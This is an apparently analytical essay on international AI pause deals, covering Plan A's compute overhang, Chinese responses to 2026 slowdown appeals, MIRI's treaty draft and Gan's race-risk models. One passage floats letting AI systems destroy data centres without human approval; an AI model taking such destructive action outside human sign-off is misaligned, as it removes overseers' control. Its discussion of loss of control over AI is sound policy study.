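Most of the compute growth in Plan A happens before the five-year pause. Davidson calculates that the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. This compute overhang makes a broken deal much more dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, which is still little time to react.

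The pause would also create an overhang of methods. Companies could keep inventing algorithms, and governments would ban the dangerous ones after publication. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once.

Who would jump ahead depends on how the pause ends. In the scenario, the restart is a joint decision made once people trust the AI systems of the time, so it need not become a race. If it did, compute would matter most, because the methods would be published and nobody would have a head start in them. The United States would have more compute than any other country, but only a small advantage over China. In Gan's main example, the United States can recover from a temporary Chinese lead because its research is more than seven times as fast at the same capability. If its research were only 1.3 times as fast, it could not count on recovering.

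If the deal collapsed and both countries destroyed the new compute, they would be left with the chips from before the deal that they had kept in storage. The United States would again have ten times as much compute as China. But China would have learned the best American methods and probably how to make the best chips, so it would still be better off than before the deal.

Given these figures, China also has a reason not to carry out its threat. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centres and loses its own, China goes from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. It also wrecks its own economy, since the factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres would have to be destroyed too. Davidson thinks that both governments would hesitate, and that with an explosion this fast, a few days of hesitation could decide the outcome.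 A possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval, which would require a lot of trust in AI.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry that a country might trigger the destruction on purpose. If the American economy depended more on AI chips than the Chinese one, China could gain by destroying both countries' compute. The review adds that experts would argue over whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. Ordinary politics could also be an obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, given that Canada was chosen as an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks this would be manageable if the money were good enough.

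Thomas Larsen and his co-authors knew about the overhang when they wrote Plan A. Larsen argues that building more data centres is a good idea only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable. Davidson would instead start by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software. The world could build more compute later if it needed to, whereas persuading governments to demolish data centres would be very hard. The ban would also roughly preserve today's shares of compute, so it would be better for the United States and worse for everyone whom Plan A helps to catch up. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that limiting compute would be easier to enforce and calls for more work on the idea.

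### Cheating to hold the rival back

A secret programme can be worthwhile even if it is slow. If the United States complies with a pause, China gains a little ground with every month of hidden work, even if it works too slowly to keep up in open competition. The United States would also gain from hidden work if China complied. A government could therefore sign mainly to slow its rival. A participant in the discussion of the announcement argued that a lower ceiling would not help, since each country would still gain power by secretly exceeding it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when breaking them would benefit them.

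Plan A's main reply is that a hidden project would be too small. It estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, the legal frontier would keep advancing, so the hidden project would fall behind.

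A project at the top of that range would start with a non-negligible amount of compute, about 1.75 percent of what the United States had before the deal. That is almost exactly what the research speed of the follower in Gan's main example implies. But Gan's follower doubles its compute every six months, while a hidden project would struggle to get any new chips. By 2033 the hidden project's share of the world's compute would have fallen from 1.4 percent to about 0.014 percent. Growth in legal compute is therefore a good defence against hidden chips, though it increases the danger from a government that takes over its own declared data centres and starts racing.

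The defence is weaker from 2035 to 2040, when the legal frontier stands still and a hidden project could gain on it. The authors expect lie detectors and better monitoring to have ruled out hidden projects by then, but nobody can yet test that prediction. They also cite the risk from hidden projects when they argue against a proposal to dismantle the whole chip industry. Dismantling it would remove the overhang and might take 10 to 20 years to reverse, but they argue that it would leave so little legal compute that 100,000 hidden chips could give their owner a real strategic advantage.

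Countries could also gain without hiding anything. One critic, commenting on the plan's announcement, imagines an Indian company that publishes a new training method in too little detail for others to reproduce it, with the approval of a lenient regulator. Its models get slightly better, other companies do the same, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. The critic expects many such cases, and thinks the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. Plan A is vulnerable to this because governments would settle each dispute by bargaining. It rejects more formal procedures, arguing that open research and the threat to destroy compute would already be better than no deal.

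## Why China may refuse an agreement that keeps it second

Plan A would give China American methods and a larger share of the world's compute. A simpler deal, in which both countries stop training at their current levels, would give China neither and keep it behind for as long as the deal lasted. Several Chinese commentators think American appeals for a pause are meant to do this, though the Chinese government has said less about it.

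### What the Chinese government said

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for "open and inclusive" AI development and said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper global governance. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) interprets this as rejecting a slowdown. But in the quoted remarks, Guo neither says whether China would join a pause that also bound American companies nor accuses the United States of protecting its lead.

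In July, President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai body whose 29 founding members do not include the United States, and urged countries to embrace open-source AI, Euronews reported. In the same speech, he also said AI must stay "always under human control", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

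The most specific terms came from the state broadcaster, CCTV, in a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. CCTV said the two sides must distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States must prove that any rules bind its own companies equally. It suggested audits of Anthropic as a start. It also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. These terms leave room for a limit on dangerous models, but a broadcaster's post does not commit the government to them.

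The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, because it had already restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework. This assessment is generous, because the framework is secret and the Illinois audit requirement that the think tank cites does not start until January 2028.

### What Chinese commentators said

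The accusation that America wants to preserve its lead comes mainly from commentators. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the appeals a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not produced an overwhelming lead. Qi points out that Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would slow only China.

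Scholars at Fudan University who examined Anthropic's June appeal cited analysts who expected a pause to raise barriers for new companies and extend Anthropic's advantage. They also argued that nobody has a working standard for verifying a pause, that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities. If the last point is right, China would refuse even a pause that favoured it.

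Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes an exchange in Beijing between an American columnist and a Chinese counterpart. The columnist remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but a weaker power might distrust an agreement to manage a rivalry for the same reason.

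Beijing also has a reason to want a pause. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power, and that an out-of-control AI could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it can manage Chinese laboratories and worries more about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, a halt to American training would have some value to China even if it kept China in second place.

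### When a mutual pause would keep China second

How much China would lose by stopping depends on what would happen otherwise. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, and if that gap persisted, China would lose little from a freeze. The Global Times article instead cites a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead. A government that believes it is about to catch up has much more to lose. But if American companies automate their research first, with many times as much compute, China could fall far behind, and an early freeze might be better than any agreement it could get later.

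The terms of an agreement matter as much as its timing. In the slowdown example based on Gan's model, two similar-sounding agreements could have different results. China is 30 units, or about six months, behind the United States. Each month the United States advances by 4.9 units, China's own research adds 1, and diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap.

Suppose both countries halve their research. The United States then advances by 2.45 units a month, and China's own research adds 0.5. The gap settles at (2.45 − 0.5) / 0.13, or 15 units. China is still about six months behind at the slower pace, but the difference in ability is half as large as before.

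If the United States also halves diffusion, for example by stopping much of the distillation, the gap stays at 30 units. Because both countries are moving at half speed, China's lag doubles to about 12 months. Amodei asked for a slowdown and a distillation crackdown together, so the Chinese suspicion has some basis.

| Terms | Effect on China |
|---|---|
| Both stop training where they are | Its models stay second |
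| Both may train up to the current American level | It draws level, after about 12 months in Gan's main example |
| Both halve their research | The capability gap halves |
| Both halve their research and the United States halves diffusion | The capability gap stays the same and the lag in months doubles |
| Both stop training and the United States tightens chip controls | Its models stay second and it is weaker when training restarts |

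A shared ceiling at the American level would most directly address China's objection to staying second. But until China caught up, it would have the same effect as a halt by the United States alone, which the American government has already ruled out. Both countries might more easily accept a ceiling that rose on a fixed schedule, because China would be second only temporarily.

### Chip production during a pause

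A pause on training usually doesn't restrict chipmaking, so China could narrow the compute gap during the pause, depending on how many chips each country adds.

Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China one, and the United States adds another nine during a year-long pause. The Institute for Progress projections for 2026, described earlier, give three possible rates for China:

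| American additions compared with China's | American advantage after one year |
|---|---|
| 31 times as large (no smuggling) | 14 to 1 |
| 10 times as large (smuggling at the usual rate) | 9.5 to 1 |
| Twice as large (direct sales of advanced chips allowed) | 3.3 to 1 |

At current rates, a one-year pause would not narrow the gap. The gap would narrow if Washington relaxed its controls, or if American companies bought fewer chips because they could not use them for training. If those companies added only two units while China added 0.9, the ratio would fall to 5.8 to 1.

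Chinese factories could do little to change this in a year. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. China still depends on foreign firms for the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra argues that China has the engineers, electricity and capital it needs, and lacks only the hardware. A much longer pause or a long slowdown could give Chinese factories time to catch up.

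The ratio of American to Chinese compute matters most if the pause ends in a race, but China's total matters more if China breaks the agreement while the United States still observes it. In the middle row of the table, China's compute grows from 1 to 1.9 units, which makes its research about 1.4 times as fast under Gan's square-root rule, even though the American advantage also grows slightly. This gives Beijing good reason to keep chips out of an agreement and Washington good reason to include them.

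China would probably resist limits on its chip industry anyway. Its effort to build a domestic supply chain began long before the American restrictions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a compromise on exports, in which the United States would sell China chips of the same quality as those China can make itself, and so keep a fixed advantage in compute. Chinese companies would get better chips as their own industry improved, but the fixed American advantage would keep China permanently second.

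### Salib's proposal to trade throttling for pacing

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib assume that China will refuse permanent second place. In their October essay for Lawfare, they conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress, to encourage a mutual deal. Under the deal, the United States would give up throttling and China would agree to pace its development. Washington already has tools it could use to make this threat, including chip controls, limits on renting American chips abroad and action against distillation.

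The threat is meant to change what China expects if it refuses. Gan's values for the cheating game can illustrate this, although Gan did not choose them for this purpose. In that game a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and a joint pause only 10 percent. China should accept a pause if it leaves China better off than a race would. The smallest share of control it would accept is then:

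| China's expected share of control after a race | If China believes these risks | If China sees no danger of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 35% |
| 25% | Any share, even none | 10% |

A China that sees no danger and expects half of the control from a race would refuse any agreement that gave it less than 35 percent. Throttling that halved its prospects would lower that minimum to 10 percent. Convincing it of the danger would lower the minimum to 8 percent without any threat. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, recommends something similar. She says the United States can influence China by honestly showing what it has observed, and that the Hugging Face attack is the most visceral evidence so far.

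Throttling could also backfire. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argued five months before the Lawfare essay that tighter controls make China more determined to acquire AI capability, because they worsen the shortage that motivates it. According to Chan and The Cipher Brief, the controls have pushed Chinese companies towards self-reliance. If so, the threat would weaken each year that China refused, so it would work best if a deal followed quickly.

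The threat of throttling would also contradict CCTV's first condition. Beijing wants to keep safety separate from competition, but throttling would use an advantage in that competition to win an agreement on safety. Chinese commentators who already see the appeals as containment would take the threat as proof that they are right.

Even a successful threat would only get China to sign an agreement, not ensure that it complies. An essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, written before the May summit, gives a low rating to the Chinese government's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. China would also doubt American commitments, since a later president could restore the controls after China had slowed down. Both sides would need verification, and China would need some way to respond if the controls returned.

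The United States has not used its chip controls this way so far. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Trump agreed in December 2025 to sell China better chips and apparently got nothing in return. That concession may not have been worth much, since The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that China did not want the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China might still accept Nvidia's best chips, so Washington may still have something to offer.

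A larger obstacle is that the American government does not want the deal the threat is supposed to secure. According to Forlini, Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Nobody has tested whether China would refuse a fair mutual pause, because Washington has not publicly offered one.

### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, but announced no limit on the speed of AI development. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence"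 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text still says "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

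On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. It did not offer to ease the controls in exchange for an agreement to slow AI development. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

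Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should have at least "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. The clearest result was an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. It extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

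None of these agreements requires either country to give up ground in AI, which probably made them easier to reach. The Center for American Progress had proposed five outcomes for the September talks, including an incident channel, a shared definition of a genuine security threat and a working group on pacing. Only the channel has clearly come about. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

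## A worldwide halt and the developers outside it: the MIRI treaty draft

An agreement between the United States and China would leave every other country free to keep developing AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) estimate that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with the two countries in a couple of years. They therefore drafted a worldwide treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

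### Limits on training and chips

The treaty counts the calculations, or operations, that a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Less than 10²² operations | Needs no approval |

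The upper limit is well below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The treaty would let their owners keep running them. The 2023 letter would have let weaker developers train models up to GPT-4's level. Under this treaty, a start-up without a frontier model could not legally train one, while Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling theirs.

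To enforce the limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a declared data centre open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few individuals. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register their clusters, although the authors' own timetable allows up to two years for the smallest:

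| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, governments would register each size at about the time it could finish its first banned run.

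### Why a cap on training size helps smaller developers

AI can keep progressing under a cap on operations because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years and would fit under the treaty's limit after a little over four. After a little more than eight years, it would need only 10²², which 16 undeclared chips could perform in a week.

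Smaller developers would gain most from the cap. A company with 100,000 chips could otherwise train a far larger model than one with 1,000, but under the cap both could complete the largest run allowed, the larger company in three hours and the smaller one in 12 days. The larger company could still test more ideas in small runs, so it would probably find better methods first. But it could no longer use them in a larger run than its rivals, and its lead would shrink to the methods it kept secret.

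The cap could lose its effect much sooner, because other estimates of the yearly improvement are higher:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a 10²⁶ task fits under 10²⁴ | Time until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls two- to sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, measured a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, and expected about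 20-fold in the following year.

Scher's figures are for catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower can learn from a model that already exists. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. All these rates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct comparisons ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year and describes the method as quite unreliable.

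Small developers may also have benefited less from better methods than these rates imply. Earlier research had found that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main improvements on small models and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at that scale, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been much smaller if training runs had not kept growing. A cap would stop that growth, so it might slow improvement in methods too.

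This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates, but not a reason to rely on a cap alone. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their totals leave out gains from better training data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of progress. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

### The ban on research

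The treaty would ban research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on designing better AI chips, and on training one model across many scattered sites. It would also ban publishing or teaching such work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Any training run above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

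If the ban worked, 10²⁴ operations would yield the same capability every year, and small developers would stop gaining ground. The ban would also protect the incumbents' trade secrets, because rivals could not publish those methods or legally work them out for themselves. Plan A would instead make the companies publish them.

The authors say they are "not excited" about restricting research. The ban would end the careers of many people who have done nothing dangerous, and customers would lose many of the improvements that make AI cheaper. It would also be hard to enforce against a few people with ordinary computers. A single missed discovery could matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

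Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out two further weaknesses. Researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring, and rules for human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems can do the research. Barnett also helped write the treaty, which lets people keep running existing models because those of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. It is harder to assume this of today's models now that Moonshot gets some research help from its own. A treaty signed today might have to monitor how people use existing models, which Barnett considers much harder than monitoring training.

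### Published models and countries outside the treaty

The treaty limits further training on models that anyone can already download, but it does not withdraw them. Sixteen undeclared H100s could reach the training limit in about ten weeks, so a small group could modify a published model considerably without attracting attention.

The largest models would be harder to use in secret. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes of chip memory the treaty allows an undeclared cluster. Most K3 users would therefore need a monitored data centre, but smaller open-weight models could run almost anywhere.

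Members would normally not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that refused to join, though those countries could still rent monitored computing power in member countries. A non-member that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. Members that broke the rules would face the same.

Staying outside the treaty would be the worst position if these measures worked, but if they failed, an outsider could overtake both superpowers while the treaty kept them from advancing. The nuclear precedent is mixed, since India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel probably has them.

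### Can only a limit on hardware restrain open-weight models?

Some supporters of a halt want to end AI chip production altogether, mainly because of open-weight models. If these models match the frontier within months, even perfect safety rules for Anthropic and OpenAI would delay a dangerous capability only by those months. Weights and research papers are easy to copy, but training a stronger model still takes thousands of specialised chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A whole chip industry would also be much harder for a government to hide than a data centre.

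Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips are easier to track than secret data centres, especially as developers learn to train one model across many small sites. But they recommend tracking chips, which doesn't require a ban on making them.

A production ban would leave existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. As training becomes more efficient, old chips can do more. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 H100s about 12 days. After three years, 3,700 chips could reach the same capability in the same time if efficiency improved threefold each year, or 100 chips if it improved tenfold.

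The treaty would ban chip production only if monitoring failed, because new chips are valuable for running safe models. Dismantling existing chips and factories as well, a proposal that Plan A rejects, would leave more time to stop a country that broke out of the agreement. Hardware limits are therefore probably the best way to prevent stronger open-weight models, but they would need the research ban to last, and they would do little about Kimi K3.

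### The states that would run the treaty

The United States and China are the clearest winners inside the treaty. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A French company would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²² operations. Both governments would also receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned about other countries' AI projects. Surprise inspections would need the Council's unanimous approval, so only the two superpowers could block inspections of their own sites.

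China would do better under this treaty than under most proposed freezes. By default, members could sell one another AI chips, which would undo most of the American export controls. The United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines, and the Council could limit how many chips the world makes each year. The authors accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would keep the best existing models, but they could not use their larger supply of chips to train better ones.

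Taiwan and the Netherlands control the most important parts of the chip supply but would have no seat on the Council at first. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating compute makes a treaty easier because fewer governments have to agree. This concentration also gives those governments more to bargain with.

### Who is ahead when a country leaves or the treaty ends

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop any country from leaving with an advantage. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This might work against a small country. But if the United States or China left, it would probably keep its chips, because neither is likely to give up its data centres voluntarily and forcing either to do so could start a war.

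Lennart Finke (2026) plans for this less favourable case in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The paper assumes that China and the NATO countries cap training compute, that the United States starts seven months ahead, and that no country can switch off another's chips. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

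Under a cap without a research ban, five years of threefold annual improvements would let a run of 10²⁴ operations match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Any member with a few hundred chips could train such a model, so the original seven-month lead would mean little. When the cap ended, the country with the most chips could combine the new methods with much larger training runs and jump ahead. That country would be the United States if it had kept its present advantage, but the free trade in chips that MIRI proposes could have reduced that advantage. A successful research ban and a limit on chip production would leave countries much closer to where they started. Finke warns that developers who expect a treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing, which favours companies that can afford to stockpile chips.

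Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice, the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. The notice period is meant to give members time to respond if an outsider obtains enough chips to train at the cap. It may be too short between superpowers, because a follower's catch-up time shrinks as compute grows. Extending Gan's main example with the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about three months after a three-year pause. If China then started training on the day it gave notice, it would reach the American frontier about a month before it could legally leave.

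Countries have left arms treaties to pursue weapons the treaties denied them. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which had allowed it a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. China would be in a similar position under a freeze that kept its models second, so the chip sales that reduce the US advantage may also keep China in the treaty.

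## How each outcome counts when catastrophe means extinction

For someone who defines catastrophe as human extinction, the chance that any developer builds AI that kills everyone matters far more than whether Anthropic, China or Moonshot AI wins. That chance depends on how many developers get close to dangerous capabilities, how careful they are and how much they hurry. A pause can improve one of these factors and make another worse.

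Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive. If half of such catastrophes led to extinction, an 80 percent risk of catastrophe would mean a 40 percent risk of extinction. Policies would still rank in the same order if that fraction were the same under each policy.

### Two developers and one pause

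Suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of building AI that kills everyone, and the two chances are independent. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the total risk is 19 percent.

Now suppose a pause binds only the more careful developer, which uses the time for safety research and halves its risk to 5 percent. The other developer sees a chance to win, cuts corners and doubles its risk to 20 percent. Humanity survives both with a probability of 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, so the total risk rises from 19 to 24 percent. The pause would have lowered the total only if the other developer's risk had stayed below about 15 percent.

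A rival might not react this way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize. In the main case, if one company holds back a lot, its rivals also slow down, but by less. If the prize is smaller, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

The example also assumes that both developers finish. If the first to finish could stop the other, only the winner's risk would count. Before the pause, that risk would be 10 percent whoever won. After it, the careful developer would have to win at least two times in three to keep the total risk at or below 10 percent.

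### If today's leading companies stay ahead

A pause that protects today's leading companies keeps the number of dangerous developers small. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten.

Fewer competitors may also hurry less. In Gan's model, a company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

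| Companies | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a common speed limit that delays them by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, with no commercial reward for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, with the common speed limit that suits them best | 69 months | 6% |

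The first three rows differ only because of speed, since Gan assumes the total risk at any given speed is the same for two companies as for five. When Gan instead assumes each additional company adds its own risk, the total also rises with the number of companies.

Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that three companies would race at the assumed speed. The table therefore can't show how dangerous today's race is. But it suggests that keeping the same three companies in front does little to improve the chance of survival if they keep racing. Most of the benefit comes from slowing all three together, and much less from one company slowing alone.

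Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also helps less than one might expect. If all three companies raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent, because they also speed up by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan accepts that audits can lower the risk but expects the race to continue as before.

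### If a rival state catches up

The model of competing companies leaves out foreign rivals. Gan's two-country model, which also produced the catch-up times described earlier, includes one and divides the danger into two parts. One is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up every month. The other is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which builds up as capability rises. Safety research reduces both:

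monthly danger = (danger from having the model + danger from improving it) × *e*^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the leader's normal rate adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the danger from every later model to *e*^(−1.03), or 36 percent, of what it would have been. If *H* is the sum of the monthly danger over the whole race, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 gives a 75 percent chance.

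While it lasts, a pause stops the danger from training stronger models, but not the danger from existing ones. A slowdown gives safety research more time before each new model arrives, but also exposes the world to each model for longer. It helps only if the extra research reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is on this scale.

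Gan's main scenario assumes that the leader faces a 75 percent risk at full speed, a number the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that each kind of danger contributes half of this risk, that three-quarters of it comes in the last three months of an 18-month race, and that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's normally does. The percentages below apply to this scenario and are not forecasts for the United States and China.

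If the leader were alone, a monthly ceiling on risk would cut its risk from 75 to 65 percent. A rule that only older models may assist with AI research would cut it to 68 percent. But if a follower races at full speed, the same rules raise the world's risk from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent:

| What the leader does while the follower races | World's risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | World's risk if the follower continues |
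|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

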